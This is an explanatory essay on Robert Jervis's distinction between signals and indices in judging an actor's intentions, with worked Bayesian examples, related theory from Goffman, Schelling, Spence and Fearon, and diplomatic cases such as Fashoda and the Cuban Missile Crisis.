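# Signals and Indices: How Observers Judge Another Actor's Intentions

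## Why intentions are hard to read

Signals and indices are two kinds of evidence that one party, the observer, can use to judge the intentions of another, the actor. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) drew the distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states see one another and try to control how they are seen. Roughly, a signal is something the actor says or does to shape how the observer sees them, and an index is something the observer believes the actor could not fake. Jervis wrote about governments, but hosts and guests also have to judge each other's intentions, as do employers and job applicants.

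Observers cannot see intentions, so they infer them from what they can see or hear, such as tanks moving towards a border or a speech about peace. People make inferences about the physical world too, but the sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that social life is the only setting where the objects of inference deliberately help or hinder it. He quoted an example from an earlier sociologist, William I. Thomas, in which a host cannot establish scientifically that a guest won't steal the spoons, and invites him on the inference that he won't. A guest who does plan to steal them will try to hinder that inference by being good company.

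Hostile and friendly actors both gain by looking friendly, and friendly actors know that a hostile actor in their place would want to offer the same reassurances. An observer who understands this has some reason to doubt every reassurance, including the true ones. In *Interview with Robert Jervis* (2014), conducted by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, Jervis expressed the driving idea of his first book as a question, "why should we believe anything?", which Ken Booth and Wheeler quote in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022).

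Mistakes in either direction are harmful. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) notes that states that come to see another state as hostile often realign their alliances, build arms, mobilise troops, strike first or try to drain the other's resources. If the other state was only frightened, these measures frighten it more, and its reaction then seems to confirm the original suspicion. Jervis called this the spiral model. He contrasted it with a deterrence model for rivals driven by ambition rather than fear (Nazi Germany is the usual example), where concessions encourage further ambition and only the threat of resistance contains it. On Booth and Wheeler's account, Jervis saw decision-makers' basic task as finding out which situation they were in and then choosing a response. This is difficult because an arms build-up can occur in both.

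Jervis came to his dissertation topic through a dispute of this sort. In Jervis and Gavin (2019), *An Interview with Robert Jervis*, he recalled a conference on deterrence at Berkeley, in about 1964, where the economist Thomas Schelling and the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport gave public talks. He concluded, though he granted that others might disagree, that the two men shared the same general theories about the world but differed about what the Soviet Union was like, and so about what threats or conciliation would do in that case. If he was right, better evidence about the Soviet Union might have settled their argument, while a better theory of threats would not have.

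### Types, pooling and separating

Economists describe this situation as a signalling game, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines as one in which one player knows something that the other does not. The informed player's private information is called its type, which might be a worker's ability or, in this report, whether an actor is benign or hostile. The uninformed player sees what the informed player does, draws conclusions, and responds. Dividing actors into only two types is a simplification. Jervis allowed that a state could seek security and gain at once, or want different things on different issues.

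Types pool when they all behave alike, so observing their behaviour does not change the observer's belief. Types separate when each behaves differently, so a single observation reveals the actor's type. Much behaviour falls between these cases and shifts the observer's belief without making it certain.

An 1839 American guide to manners, which Goffman quotes in a footnote to the 1956 edition of his book, gives a good everyday example of pooling. If you warmly tell a visitor that you are glad to see him, he will be pleased. If he then hears you say the same to twenty other people, he will realize that the courtesy was worth nothing and resent it a little. He has learned that you greet welcome and unwelcome guests the same way.

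Two of Sobel's examples show how much signals vary in what they reveal. A diploma on a doctor's wall is decent evidence of training, because a doctor who forges one faces heavy penalties, though it does not prove that she is any good. An old friend can leave a telephone message with almost no effort, and he could leave the same message whether he wanted to talk about old times or ask a favour, so it is close to useless for telling which he wants.

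### The likelihood ratio

How much an observer learns from an act depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is from one type of actor than from the other. For example, if the observer starts out thinking an actor is equally likely to be benign or hostile (an even prior), we can imagine 100 actors of each type.

Suppose an observer faces 100 benign actors and 100 hostile ones, and 90% of the benign actors and 80% of the hostile ones make some friendly gesture. The observer sees 170 gestures, 90 of them from benign actors, so its belief that an actor who makes the gesture is benign rises from 50% to 90/170, or 53%. If 60% of the benign actors but only 10% of the hostile ones perform a different act, seeing that act raises the belief from 50% to 60/70, or 86%. The likelihood ratio is 1.125 for the gesture and 6 for the act.

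The general rule is Bayes' rule:

belief after = (*b* × prior) / (*b* × prior + *h* × (1 − prior))

Here *b* is the share of benign actors who behave this way, *h* is the share of hostile actors who do, and the prior is the observer's belief before seeing the behavior. Sobel's definition of equilibrium includes the same rule, requiring the observer's beliefs to match how each type of actor actually behaves.

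For a given prior, the observer's updated belief depends only on the ratio of the two percentages. An act that 6% of benign actors and 1% of hostile ones perform also has a ratio of 6, so it raises belief to the same 86%, though the observer will see it less often.

The friendly gesture reassures almost nobody, but leaving it out is dangerous. Ten benign actors and twenty hostile ones omit it, so an observer who notices the omission lowers its estimate that the actor is benign to one in three. That is enough reason for hostile actors to keep making the gesture. Similarly, in Sobel's labour-market example of pooling, every worker can end up sending the same signal because employers would treat anyone who departed from it as the least able.

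The observer's prior belief also matters. If it thinks only one actor in ten is benign, then out of 1,000 actors it expects 100 to be benign and 900 to be hostile. It expects 60 of the benign actors and 90 of the hostile ones to perform the more telling act, so seeing that act raises its belief that an actor is benign from 10% to 40%. The observer still thinks the actor is probably hostile, even though it has learned a good deal and reasoned correctly. The friendly gesture raises its belief only to 11%.

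The observer cannot get the percentages from the arithmetic. No government has a hundred benign states and a hundred hostile ones to count, so the observer has to guess how each type would behave, using the theories it already holds. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), summarizes the main finding of Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) as that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. An observer who expects hostility may therefore count its suspicion twice, once in the prior and again in its estimate of what a hostile actor would be willing to stage. *How I Got Here* (Jervis, 2020) gives an example from Jervis's childhood. In the late 1940s he pestered his parents about how America should respond to the Soviet Union for shooting down what he took to be innocent American aircraft. The Soviets correctly called them spy planes.

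### What Jervis took from Goffman and Schelling

Jervis says he built his first book on the work of Goffman and Schelling. Goffman distinguished between the expressions a person gives and those he gives off. The expressions a person gives are words, or substitutes for words, that he uses openly to convey what everyone knows they mean. The expressions he gives off are the much wider range of actions that other people treat as symptoms, because they expect that he did them for some reason other than to inform anyone. Observers know that people like to present themselves in a good light, so they check the conduct a person can control against the conduct he seems unable to control.

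Goffman's examples come from a crofting community he had studied in Shetland. When one crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland, she listened politely to his praise but watched how quickly he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed. Visitors praise the food whether they love it or hate it, so in the terms of the worked example praise has a ratio close to 1, while few people who hate a dish eat it quickly. When she wanted to know what one acquaintance thought of another, she waited until the second was deep in conversation with a third person and then studied the first one's face. He was not talking to the second and did not know anyone was watching, so he sometimes let his real feelings show.

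Goffman thought the contrast between words and other behaviour had only an initial validity, since people can fake both. Islanders inside a dark cottage could often watch a neighbour coming for tea without being seen, and some enjoyed seeing him drop whatever expression he had been wearing and put on a sociable one just before he reached the door. Some visitors realised this and put on the smile a long way from the house, where it was evidence of little except that they knew about the watching.

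Goffman called this an information game, a potentially endless cycle of concealment, discovery and false revelation. He thought the observer was likely to keep the advantage however long the game went on, because people seem better at seeing through faked spontaneity than at producing it. He offered this as a suggestion and did not test it, and he described his illustrations as ranging from respectable research to colourful memoirs. His book also gives some reason to doubt the observer's advantage, since he remarks that audiences who are already sceptical tend to seize on trifling flaws as a sign that the whole performance is false. Such observers will catch many fakes, but they will also misjudge honest people who make small mistakes.

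Schelling approached the problem by studying threats. Jervis drew on Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for, among other things, the idea of strategic interaction, in which a rational state acts in anticipation of how others will respond, knowing that they are also anticipating what it will do. Schelling's work on nuclear weapons made beliefs about the other side central. As Snyder explains the argument, once each side has weapons that can survive a first strike, the number of warheads no longer shows who has the advantage in a confrontation. The advantage goes to the side more willing to stand firm while both run the risk that the conflict escalates out of control.

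Resolve of that kind is a type in Sobel's sense, and an observer cannot measure it directly. A timid government has an incentive to look resolute, just as a hostile one has an incentive to look friendly. Credibility, Schelling's major concern, is thus the reverse of the reassurance problem, because the actor wants others to believe that it is dangerous. Snyder describes Jervis's first book as an adaptation of Goffman's insights to this concern with bargaining. The crofter's wife in Goffman's example watches for what people reveal unintentionally. A government familiar with Schelling's work expects such scrutiny and considers in advance what it would like to appear to reveal by accident.

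A benign actor can reason in the same way. If it understands likelihood ratios, it will look for acts that hostile actors rarely perform, and perform them where the observer can see. The observer may well realise that the acts were chosen for this purpose, but they can still be good evidence if hostile actors are unlikely to imitate them. If the observer decides that half of all hostile actors would now stage the act that raised belief to 86%, the figure falls to 55%, barely higher than after the friendly gesture. If hostile actors would still perform it only one time in ten, the figure stays at 86%, however deliberate the act was. The value of the act as evidence therefore depends on what hostile actors would be able and willing to imitate, which the observer cannot see either.

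## Signals and indices defined

Jervis divides evidence into signals and indices, which allows for the fact that observers can only guess what a hostile actor would imitate. *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy* (Wong, 2016) quotes both definitions from page 18 of Jervis's book. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning comes from "tacit or explicit understandings among the actors". An index is a statement or action that contains "some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct" because it is "inextricably linked" to the actor's capabilities or intentions.

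### What makes a signal

Jervis counts both statements and actions as possible signals or indices. A government can signal without saying anything, for instance by recalling its ambassador, and a spoken sentence can contain an index. In her 2005 draft *Notes on signaling theory*, Judith Donath, a scholar of online communication, describes a guest who accepts an extra-big helping of the host's special dish. He may be hungry or just polite, but either way his accent can show where he comes from. In Jervis's terms, his words are a signal, and most listeners would treat his accent as an index.

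A signal gets its meaning from the "understandings" in the definition, which can be tacit or explicit. Recalling an ambassador means anger only because governments have long treated it that way, which is a tacit understanding. Two armies that agree in writing on what a white flag means have an explicit one. Donath calls this mapping between signals and meanings a code, and points out that people who don't share a code will misread each other's messages. She adds that signalling theorists have paid little attention to this problem, because most of their models assume that everyone reads a message correctly and deal only with whether it is honest.

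A shared understanding establishes what an act means, but not whether the message is true. A government can recall its ambassador to signal anger it doesn't feel. Observers therefore need some reason beyond the signal itself to believe it, such as the sender's record of honesty, a penalty for lying, or custom. Wong quotes a later passage in which Jervis remarks that governments may rely on messages a high official delivers in person, since lying to someone's face differs from lying in a document. Wong uses the passage to argue that a display of emotion could still carry meaning in diplomacy even if anyone could fake it, provided that diplomats expect each other to be more or less sincere in person.

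### What makes an index

Jervis calls the evidence "inherent" because the observer finds it in the act itself and does not have to take the actor's word for it. He also writes "some" evidence, which falls well short of proof. Wong quotes the political scientist Philip Arena's suggestion that diplomats, like poker players, may have "tells". If there is even a small chance that a state's representative will give away its type in a face-to-face meeting, whatever he says, the other side can learn something from meeting him. In the terms of the worked example, a likelihood ratio modestly above 1 would be enough.

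The rest of the definition explains why an index is evidence. The observer thinks the behaviour goes with a particular intention or ability, and that the actor could not produce it in order to mislead. Snyder stresses the second point when he describes indices as too costly, or too integral to an actor's fundamental make-up, to fake.

Observers treat a trait or act as an index only if they believe both that it is linked to the actor's intentions and that the actor cannot control it. A ruler cannot change his height, but few observers think that tall rulers start more wars, so height is not an index of whether a ruler will start one. Warm toasts at a state dinner are probably a little more common between friendly governments, but any host can give one, so they are not an index of friendliness.

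The two beliefs enter the likelihood ratio in different places:

likelihood ratio = *b* / (*h* + *c* × (1 − *h*))

Here *b* is again the share of benign actors who behave in a certain way. *h* is now the share of hostile actors who would do so with no thought of being watched, and *c* is the share of the remaining hostile actors who would stage it. The link holds when *b* is larger than *h*, and control holds when *c* is close to zero. In the earlier example, 60% of benign actors and 10% of hostile ones perform an act, which raises the observer's belief from 50% to 86%. If a third of the other hostile actors would stage the act, 40% of hostile actors perform it, and the observer's belief rises only to 60%. If the link fails instead, so that 60% of hostile actors perform the act without staging it, the observer's belief stays at 50%.

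### An index is an index to someone

The observer has to guess *b*, *h* and *c*. Jervis's wording reflects this. Wong quotes him, from page 63, as writing that people take much behaviour as an index "because it is thought to be essentially unplanned and uncalculated". Jervis is describing what observers believe, and they may be wrong.

One event can therefore be an index to one observer and noise to another. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's article on how leaders and intelligence agencies judge adversaries, illustrates this with the theory of diversionary war, which holds that governments in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to distract their people. An official who believes the theory will take riots in a rival's cities as evidence that the rival is about to turn aggressive. The official will also think this evidence is hard to fake, since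 a government is unlikely to arrange riots against itself to give a false impression. An official who rejects the theory will learn nothing reliable about the rival's foreign policy from the same riots.

Suppose both officials initially see a 20% chance that the rival plans an attack. The believer thinks unrest occurs in 60% of countries that are planning an attack and in 20% of countries that are not. Out of 100 such rivals, she expects 12 attackers with unrest and 16 peaceful countries with unrest, so news of riots raises her estimate to 12/28, or 43%. The sceptic thinks unrest is equally common in both groups, so his estimate stays at 20%. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, and they would have to settle whether the theory is true before the riots could make their estimates converge. Yarhi-Milo quotes Jervis making a similar point in an interview. He said observers read even costly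 behaviour differently because some see a correlation where others see none or a quite different one.

Yarhi-Milo's account of hawkish officials shows the same thing happening with friendly behaviour. She expects an official who already distrusts an adversary to explain away a reassuring act in one of two ways. He may decide that the adversary did it to deceive, which denies control. Or he may decide that the adversary did it for economic or domestic reasons, in which case it was sincere enough but unconnected to its foreign policy, which denies the link. The second explanation is the harder one for an actor to answer, because proving that the act was no trick does not touch it. (Yarhi-Milo went on to test her account in British and American archives.)

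Observers also differ in what they want to know. In *Content, cost and context*, a review of signalling theory for anthropologists, Barker, Power and colleagues (2019) note that one person may take a lavish gift as evidence of generosity and another as evidence of wealth. Donath's example is a woman who wears furs to look rich and tasteful. A robber may conclude that she is worth robbing, and the person she hoped to impress may conclude that she is cruel to animals. The furs are a signal to that person, though he doesn't interpret them as she intended. To the robber they are closer to an index, because he doesn't care what she meant by them.

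Under this definition, an index is whatever an observer believes in, so tea leaves are an index to anyone who reads them. Calling something an index therefore doesn't imply that it is good evidence. The definition may seem too loose, but it lets a historian say what a government relied on without first deciding whether the government was right, and describe a successful deception as a case where an observer relied on a misleading index.

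Writers who use Jervis's terms do not always distinguish whether a behavior reveals something about an actor from whether observers believe it does. Wong argues that displays of emotion are indices partly because people cannot fully control them, and cites the psychologist Paul Ekman on "micro expressions", facial movements that last less than a fifth of a second and reveal an emotion the person is trying to hide. If Ekman is right, faces contain evidence about feelings. But whether an observer has an index depends on what that observer believes. A diplomat who has never heard of micro expressions and doesn't notice them has no index, even if they are reliable evidence. Another who trusts his instinct for spotting liars has one, even if his instinct is worthless.

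### Five hard cases

In July 1914 Count Pourtalès, the German ambassador in St Petersburg, met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, for an hour and came out, according to witnesses, agitated and distraught. He wrote in his diary that war with Russia seemed unavoidable unless Austria backed down. Suppose he had cabled the same words to Berlin and Russian codebreakers had read them. The cable would be a signal to Berlin, since Pourtalès would have written it to influence his government's view of events. It would be an index of his thinking to the Russians, because he would not have known they were reading it and so could not have tailored it to them. If they suspected that he knew, they would have to treat it as a signal too. Even from an index, the Russians could learn only a limited amount, because an ambassador's opinion is not his government's intention. The political scientist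 James Fearon, whom Wong disputes, holds that Russian statements earlier that week had little effect on leaders in Berlin, who knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a newspaper prints a minister's private memo, and everyone accepts that private memos reflect real intentions. Whether the leak is an index then depends on who the observer thinks controlled it. If the observer thinks an angry official leaked the memo, it is an index. If the observer thinks the minister's own staff leaked it, it is a message from the minister, but an odd sort of signal. A signal in Jervis's sense requires an understanding that both sides share, whereas a plant works only if the reader does not recognise it as a message. A successful plant is therefore a false index. In a capital where everyone knows that a certain columnist prints what the minister wants, the shared understanding exists, and the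 same leak is an ordinary signal.

A troop mobilisation can be an index of a country's capabilities but much less of its intentions. A country cannot send divisions it doesn't have, so real divisions counted at the border are an index of what it could do. But frightened governments mobilise as well as ambitious ones, and a government that hopes to win by bluffing may do it too. Yarhi-Milo describes a "capabilities thesis", drawn largely from realist writing on international politics, which holds that changes in a state's armaments show its ability to fight and thus its intention to. Observers who accept this thesis treat mobilisation as an index of both. Governments also know that their rivals read mobilisation as a threat, and this tacit understanding means it can be a signal of resolve as well as an index of strength.

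Jervis lists anger, with grief and joy, among the displays that people often think are spontaneous. Whether a leader's visible anger is a signal or an index again depends on whether the leader can control it. On 30 September 1898, during the Fashoda Crisis, in which French and British forces met on the Upper Nile, the British ambassador Edmund Monson called on the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé. Delcassé sensed that Monson had brought a written ultimatum and declared in some agitation that France would go to war rather than accept such an insult to its honour. Monson reported to London that Delcassé was not bluffing. Wong takes the episode as evidence that diplomats learn something from emotions that they would not learn from words alone.

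It is good evidence that Monson treated the outburst as an index, but it is less clear that he was right to. In the account Wong quotes, Delcassé spoke up to stop Monson from delivering the ultimatum, so he had a motive for the display. Britain also got its way in the crisis without a war. Delcassé may have meant what he said and given in later, or he may have been less determined than he looked. Wong offers such cases as a test of whether the idea is plausible, and they are strong enough for that purpose.

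In his memoirs, the American secretary of state James Baker recalled a negotiation with President Hafez Assad of Syria in which two observers seem to have read his anger differently. A Syrian minister leaned over to Assad and warned him in Arabic that Baker was "really angry". Assad seemed puzzled and asked why Baker should be angry when they were negotiating. The minister evidently took the anger as an index, while Assad's question suggests that he had thought of anger as something negotiators put on. By Baker's account, he and Assad then made eye contact, and Assad seemed to sense that he had gone too far.

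A promise is a clear example of a signal, since its meaning depends entirely on a shared understanding of what promising is. Breaking it is a separate act, and few actors would do that to create a good impression. They also cannot undo it. As Spence (1973) observed of criminal and service records in *Job Market Signaling*, a person's history cannot be changed afterward. Observers therefore rarely need to suspect manipulation, though a government may occasionally want to look reckless, and what they infer depends mainly on why they think the promise was broken. An observer who thinks the actor broke its word because it is untrustworthy will expect it to do so again. One who thinks a bad harvest or a change of government made the promise impossible to keep has learned much less about the actor's character. Manipulation is a greater concern when a promise is kept, because an actor planning one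 large betrayal can keep many small promises first.

### Other meanings of "index"

The word has a longer history outside international relations, and readers may know a different meaning from philosophy, economics or biology.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) considered logic, in its general sense, another name for the formal study of signs (*Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, 1994). One kind of sign he identified was the index, which has an "existential relation" to what it stands for. *The Index and the Interface*, a work of media theory, gives footprints, death masks and weather vanes as examples. A footprint is an index of the foot because the foot made it. In *A Sign is Just a Sign*, the linguist Thomas Sebeok cites Rulon Wells's judgement that Peirce's notion of the index was "novel and fruitful", while his idea of a sign that imitates its object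 was as old as Plato.

Peirce and Jervis agree that an index is linked to what it indicates. Jervis also requires observers to believe that nobody could have controlled the index to mislead them. Peirce has no such requirement, because a weather vane has no intentions and no reason to mislead anyone about the wind. Peirce's relation also exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, while Jervis's index needs an observer who believes in it. Photography illustrates the difference. Theorists long treated a photograph as a physical trace of a past event, much like a footprint, and so as evidence beyond dispute. According to *The Index and the Interface*, people now doubt images that reach them through media by default. In Jervis's terms, viewers no longer believe that a picture is beyond the control of someone who wants to mislead them.

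The economist Michael Spence kept Jervis's criterion of control but dropped the requirement that an index be linked to what it is taken to reveal. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they judge by what they can observe. Spence used "signals" for the observable attributes an applicant can alter, such as education, and "indices" for those an applicant cannot, such as race and sex. Age is also an index, because applicants cannot control how it changes. Spence said in a footnote that he had borrowed the terms from Jervis and that his usage was close enough to Jervis's to justify it.

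Spence's index differs from Jervis's in that it need not be evidence of anything. In one of Spence's models, men and women are equally productive on average and have the same education costs, so an employer can learn nothing about ability from an applicant's sex alone. Sex can still affect wages. If employers judge each group by its own past record, they may come to require more education from women than from men before believing that an applicant is able. In one of Spence's examples, able workers of both sexes earn a wage of 2, but the men need 1.1 units of education to get it and the women need 1.9. Each unit of education costs them half a unit of pay, so an able man is left with 1.45 and an able woman with 1.05. To Jervis, sex would not be an index of ability for these employers, because they do not believe that it is linked to ability and use it only when interpreting an applicant's education.

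Spence's signals differ from Jervis's too, because they require no shared understanding. A student who takes a degree for pleasure may not think of himself as signalling, but Spence would still count the degree as a signal because the student could have chosen otherwise. In another footnote, Spence comes closer to Jervis. A person could buy a house to impress a lender, but it would cost far more than the loan is worth, so nobody does it, and house ownership "becomes an index" in the loan market. Here the distinction depends on whether anyone would manipulate the attribute, which is closer to what a suspicious government asks about a rival. Spence still treats this as a question of costs, not of the lender's opinion.

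Biologists use the word "index" for something physically tied to the quality it shows. Donath reports an example from John Maynard Smith and David Harper, in which a tiger advertises its size by scratching a tree. A small tiger cannot reach as high as a large one, so high marks are reliable evidence of a large tiger even though they cost the large tiger nothing. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry distinguish an index, which animals cannot fake, from a costly signal, which would be too costly to fake.

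The biologists' definition is close to Jervis's in substance, since the height of a tiger's scratch is linked to the tiger's size and protected from its control. But the biologists class an index as a kind of signal, whereas Jervis contrasts the two. They also define it by the tiger's actual reach, while Jervis defines it by what observers believe. Maynard Smith and Harper joked that the scratches would stop being reliable if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. The scratches would then no longer be an index in the biologists' sense, but for Jervis they would remain one to any tiger that hadn't heard about the boxes and could therefore be fooled.

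Donath divides signals into assessment signals and conventional signals. Conventional signals, such as wedding rings and police sirens, get their meaning from custom and stay reliable only if other people punish those who misuse them. They closely match Jervis's signals. Assessment signals are reliable in themselves. Donath includes both indices and costly signals among them, and notes that the distinction between the two is often ambiguous. Lifting a 200-pound weight, for example, is a reliable signal of strength because a weak person cannot do it.

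The weightlifter example clarifies Jervis's idea of control. The weightlifter lifts in front of people to impress them, but observers can still treat the lift as an index of strength if a weak man could not have done the same. Jervis's indices also include things that Donath would not call signals. She reserves that word for behaviour whose purpose is to indicate something, and uses "cue" for the wider class of anything an observer can use as a guide, intended or not, such as the carbon dioxide that leads a mosquito to a person. The overheard remark and the intercepted cable are cues of this sort. Jervis puts them in the same category as the weightlifter's feat because in each case the observer believes that a deceiver could not have produced the same evidence.

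Donath doubts that an index stays impossible to fake for long among people. Animals seldom find a way to fake one, she writes, but people are ingenious, and for most signals somebody eventually will. People bleach their hair, for example, or borrow an impressive car. If she is right, a definition that required an index to be truly impossible to fake would fit very little human behaviour and hardly any government behaviour, whereas Jervis's definition requires only that the observer believe it cannot be faked.

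## How indices differ from cheap talk and costly signals

Snyder wrote in 2000 that scholars commonly called Jervis's signals "cheap talk" and his indices "costly signals". Cheap talk is a message that costs its sender nothing, so any type of actor could send it. A costly signal is a deliberate act that is informative because it costs one type more than another. Snyder's comparison, which would make Jervis's terms older names for concepts that economists have since defined more exactly, is only partly right. Signals don't match cheap talk well, and indices don't match costly signals well.

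Jervis used "signal" for costly acts as well as cheap ones. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes his remark that President Kennedy's naval blockade during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a "signal which could have been a bluff". Jervis meant that the blockade was not strong proof of Kennedy's resolve. Sobel defines cheap talk as communication in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the message. A blockade does not fit that definition, because it ties up a fleet and risks a war.

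The name "costly signals" fits indices even less well. The guest's accent and the ambassador's intercepted cable are both indices, though neither man meant to provide them or gave anything up to do so. An actor sends a costly signal on purpose and wants the observer to notice it, since an unseen sacrifice can't persuade anyone. Snyder equates indices with costly signals, but his fuller description of indices is that they are too costly or too integral to fake, and the economists' term covers only the first half of that description.

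Trager credits Jervis with distinguishing evidence that an actor can manipulate from evidence that it cannot. He counts costly signals as evidence that an actor can manipulate, because a hostile state could make the same sacrifice as a friendly one, though it would not gain by doing so.

The same act can reasonably be classed as an index or a costly signal, because Jervis defines an index by what the observer believes. An observer who is sure that no hostile state would make the sacrifice the act requires can treat it as an index, much as Spence's lenders treat house ownership. An observer who thinks a deceiver might well make that sacrifice has seen only a costly signal.

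### Intended and unintended evidence

Suppose a government wants to know whether its neighbour plans to attack this year. The table sorts some reassuring evidence by whether the neighbour meant to provide it and by how hard it would be to fake.

| | Easy to fake | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | The neighbour's foreign minister says that his country has no plans to attack. | The neighbour scraps the bridging equipment its army would need to cross the border river, and invites foreign officers to watch. |
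| **Unintended** | The lights in the neighbour's defence ministry go out at six every evening. | The neighbour's army has stored no fuel or ammunition near the border. |

The minister's statement is cheap talk and the scrapped equipment is a costly signal. Both are in the top row because both economic terms describe things an actor does in order to be seen. Jervis's indices are in the bottom row. The ministry lights are an index as long as the observer believes nobody in the ministry is thinking about who can see the windows, even though the ministry could fake them just by drawing the curtains. The empty depots are a more reliable index because an army cannot attack without supplies, although it might hide them.

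An index can also fall in the top-right cell if the observer is convinced that an attacker would never give up its bridging equipment. But calling all indices costly signals would leave out the bottom row, which holds the evidence governments pay spies to collect.

The same evidence can fall into a different category depending on how the observer thinks it reached him. Quek mentions a report by the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received it shortly before he wrote his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a peaceful settlement. Quek counts the order as a costly signal, because preparing hospitals in advance makes a war less costly to fight. As with the minister's leaked memo, the order was an index to Khrushchev only if he thought Washington had not leaked it on purpose. In either case, it is hard to tell how much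 the report influenced him, because the same batch of intelligence included reports that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that an American journalist had said an invasion of Cuba was close.

### When cost separates types

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any actor, and that an act costs a benign actor 4 and a hostile one 12. A benign actor who performs the act and wins trust has a net gain of 6. A hostile actor would have a net loss of 2, so it doesn't perform the act. An observer who sees the act can therefore be sure that the actor is benign. If the act costs both types 4, both perform it for a net gain of 6, and the observer learns nothing.

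The value of trust has to lie between the two costs:

cost to a benign actor < value of being trusted < cost to a hostile actor

A difference in cost is therefore not enough to separate benign actors from hostile ones. If the act costs a benign actor 4 and a hostile one 9, the hostile actor finds it harder but still gains 1 by performing it. Nor does the act have to be costly for the benign actor. One that costs a benign actor nothing and a hostile one 12 separates them just as well, and scrapping bridging equipment comes close to this if a peaceful country had no use for it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) state in *Undermining Mental Proof* that signalling works only with behaviours that carry a net cost when someone fakes them.

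A costly signal can separate types even when it costs them all the same, if they expect different benefits from being trusted. Suppose an act costs everyone 4, and trust is worth 10 to someone who wants a long partnership but only 3 to someone who means to leave after a week. Only the first will find the act worthwhile. The signal can fail when the hostile actor has more to gain from trust. If being trusted is worth 15 to it, a cost of 12 will not deter it.

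In the earlier formula for the likelihood ratio, a higher cost lowers *c*, the share of hostile actors who would stage the behaviour. A cost high enough to deter them all reduces *c* to zero, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour goes with good intentions. Because actors differ in what they would gain and lose, a given cost will usually deter only some hostile actors, which improves the ratio but leaves the observer uncertain.

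### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments that make threats have to prove their resolve, and *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are the penalties their own public will impose if they fail to follow through.

Public vows and money already spent work differently as signals. Imagine a leader who has threatened war over a province but does not care much about it. Fighting is worth −5 to him and giving way is worth 0, so he will give way if the other side stands firm. If he has publicly vowed to fight, and breaking the vow would leave him worse off by 8, then giving way is worth −8 and he will fight. If he has spent 8 on military parades instead, fighting is worth −13 and giving way −8, so he will still give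 way. Money already spent doesn't change what he would rather do next. The other side can learn something from the parades only if leaders who don't care about the province would have thought them a waste of money.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A vow can make a threat believable, but it can also trap the leader who made it. Leaders in the model never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. Fearon acknowledged that this was puzzling, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one explanation. Mobilisation sinks costs, because a state pays for it whatever happens, but it also ties hands, because it raises the state's chance of winning and so makes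 war more attractive. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

Quek points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when an actor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. An actor bears sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. Two other combinations are possible. An actor bears installment costs later, whatever it does, as when a state that has built a nuclear base abroad has to keep maintaining it. It bears reducible costs now but recovers some or all of them if it follows through. For example, if a state builds bomb shelters and war comes, the shelters save lives that it would otherwise have lost.

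Real cases often don't fit these distinctions neatly. Fearon thought there were few pure examples of sunk costs, and Quek argues that most real signals mix several kinds. Quek also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

### Free words that carry information

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The exchange was private, Germany moved no troops, and Bismarck made no promise that German voters could hold him to. Yet Trager reports that Russia then expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and that a Russian diplomat cited Bismarck's warning as the reason his government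 dropped the idea of war.

Trager's explanation is that the warning was dangerous to give. Both governments knew that even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, which Germany had defeated six years before. Germany made the threat anyway, so Russia could conclude that Austria mattered a great deal to Germany.

In his formal model, one state (the Deterrer) first decides whether to threaten another (the Target). The threat costs nothing and doesn't change anyone's later options. The Target then decides whether to do what the Deterrer objects to and whether to prepare for a conflict, which is costly but may improve its chances. Finally, each side decides whether to go to war. In prominent earlier models, the Target could only concede or stand firm. The option to prepare makes the Deterrer's threat credible, because a bluffing Deterrer may end up facing a stronger and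 more hostile Target than if it had kept quiet.

In a much simplified example, suppose a threat has an even chance of making the Target give way, and an even chance of driving it into a hostile alliance that does the Deterrer 6 units of harm. A Deterrer that values the issue at 10 expects to gain 2 by threatening (half of 10 minus half of 6). One that values it at 4 expects to lose 1. Only the first would make the threat, so the Target can infer from a threat that the Deterrer values the issue at 10.

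Game theorists call a message costless if it is free to send, even if a bluffer later suffers from the receiver's response. In Trager's example, a message that costs the sender $100 to send is a costly signal if the receiver infers something from it. If the message is free to send but the receiver reacts by taking $100 from the sender, it is costless, though the sender loses the same amount. The distinction has some practical importance, because if messages could inform only by being costly to send, leaders could tell each other nothing of value in private.

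In the model, a very resolved state may also decline to threaten, because a threat would give the other side time to prepare. It then behaves like a state that doesn't care, so observers can't tell the two apart. Trager shows that this can lead to wars that a threat would have prevented. The absence of threats should therefore give observers little reassurance.

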